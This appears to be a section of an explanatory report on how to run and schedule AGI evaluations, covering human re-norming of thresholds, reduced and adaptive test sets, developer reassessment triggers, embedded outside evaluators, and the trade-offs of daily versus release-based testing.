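An AGI test can deal with this by measuring people again, because its threshold comes from human performance. Suppose the council replaces its 100 tasks and Clerk's score falls from 83 to 76, below the old threshold of 80. If 200 adults try the new tasks and their median score is 72, the new tasks are harder and Clerk still passes.

This correction isn't perfect, because questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for AI systems. If the new set had more memory tasks, the human median might stay at 80 while Clerk's score fell sharply. The council should also run a few unchanged models, such as ones it has downloaded, on both sets. If their scores change relative to the human median, the new set probably tests a different mix of abilities.

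### Testing with fewer questions

Many computer-based exams for people are adaptive: they use each answer to decide how hard the next question should be. They need fewer questions because they can skip those that are much too easy or too hard for the test-taker, which provide little information about ability. In the simplest form of item response theory, the information a question provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the test-taker's probability of answering correctly. A question with a 50% chance of success therefore provides about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance.

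Ndzomga tested a simpler version of this idea on eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. The correlation between agents' rankings on the reduced and full tests averaged 0.94 and was never below 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings). The method didn't work on the eighth benchmark because it had only four tasks of medium difficulty.

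The reduced tests were much worse at predicting an agent's full score. Even with the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores in the easiest trial but only 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga therefore advises against using his method for claims about absolute ability. Whether a system has crossed an AGI threshold is a question of absolute ability, so a laboratory would need the full test to decide it, though it could use the reduced test to notice that a system has overtaken its rivals.

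Questions close to a detector's threshold are the most informative, but they would wear out first if the detector used them more often than the rest.

*EarlyEval* saves money by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping the attempt once the confidence is high enough. Stopping early preserved the success rates and rankings of the tested agents. The method might be less reliable for a new kind of agent that recovers from mistakes late in a task, an ability that an AGI test should detect.

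### When developers have to reassess

Developers' safety frameworks, which cover dangerous capabilities rather than AGI, also set out when to test again. They have mostly tied new evaluations to changes in the model. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI called for new evaluations whenever effective computing power, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in method, had more than doubled. Google DeepMind, in its first framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. The companies have since revised these documents.

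Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to update their safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

A rule based on training can miss improvements in the software around a model, such as the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A rule for detecting AGI should cover those improvements too.

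In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Evaluators with enough access could see a company's record of changes instead of inferring them from the product's behaviour. They could also test models without safeguards, and might be able to run private questions on machines they control. The company grants this access and could restrict it, so the evaluators would need a right to publish their results and to report any refusal.

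### Daily testing and its alternatives

Daily testing makes most sense when a product can change without notice, late detection would be dangerous, and a computer can grade the answers. It also makes it harder for a company to prepare a product for a known test date. But tests of strong agents have caused security incidents, so more frequent testing adds risk as well as cost.

Testing at each release allows much deeper assessments than testing daily. Suppose a laboratory has $800,000 a year for 100 systems, or $8,000 for each. At $3.26 a task, the median in Ndzomga's programming data, it could give each system about 2,450 tasks a year, which is fewer than seven a day or 245 at each of ten releases. The standard error would be 19 percentage points for one day's score, compared with about three for a release test.

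Suppose a release raises a system's score from 50% to 60%, and the laboratory accepts one false alarm a year across all 100 systems. The release test would detect the rise immediately about half the time, and the average delay would be 34 days. Daily testing with CUSUM would take about two months or more to detect it, compared with ten days if each daily test had 50 questions. Even if the rise came between releases without warning, release tests would take about 52 days on average to detect it, so daily testing would have no clear advantage. On a fixed budget, daily testing mostly spreads the same evidence over more tests.

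Testing after a detected change is cheapest if products rarely change. At 86 suspected changes a year across 100 systems, it would cut the ARC-AGI-3 bill from $633 million to $1.5 million. However, this relies on the cheap daily check, which misses many changes outside the model. Embedded evaluators could report some of those changes.

For most laboratories, the best schedule would be a full assessment at each major release and after each confirmed change, plus one on a random day in every quarter. If each system had ten releases a year, the release and random-day assessments for 100 systems would cost about $1.1 million a year at $800 each. Daily testing would then be worth adding only for automatically graded tasks, and mainly for the few systems already close to the threshold.
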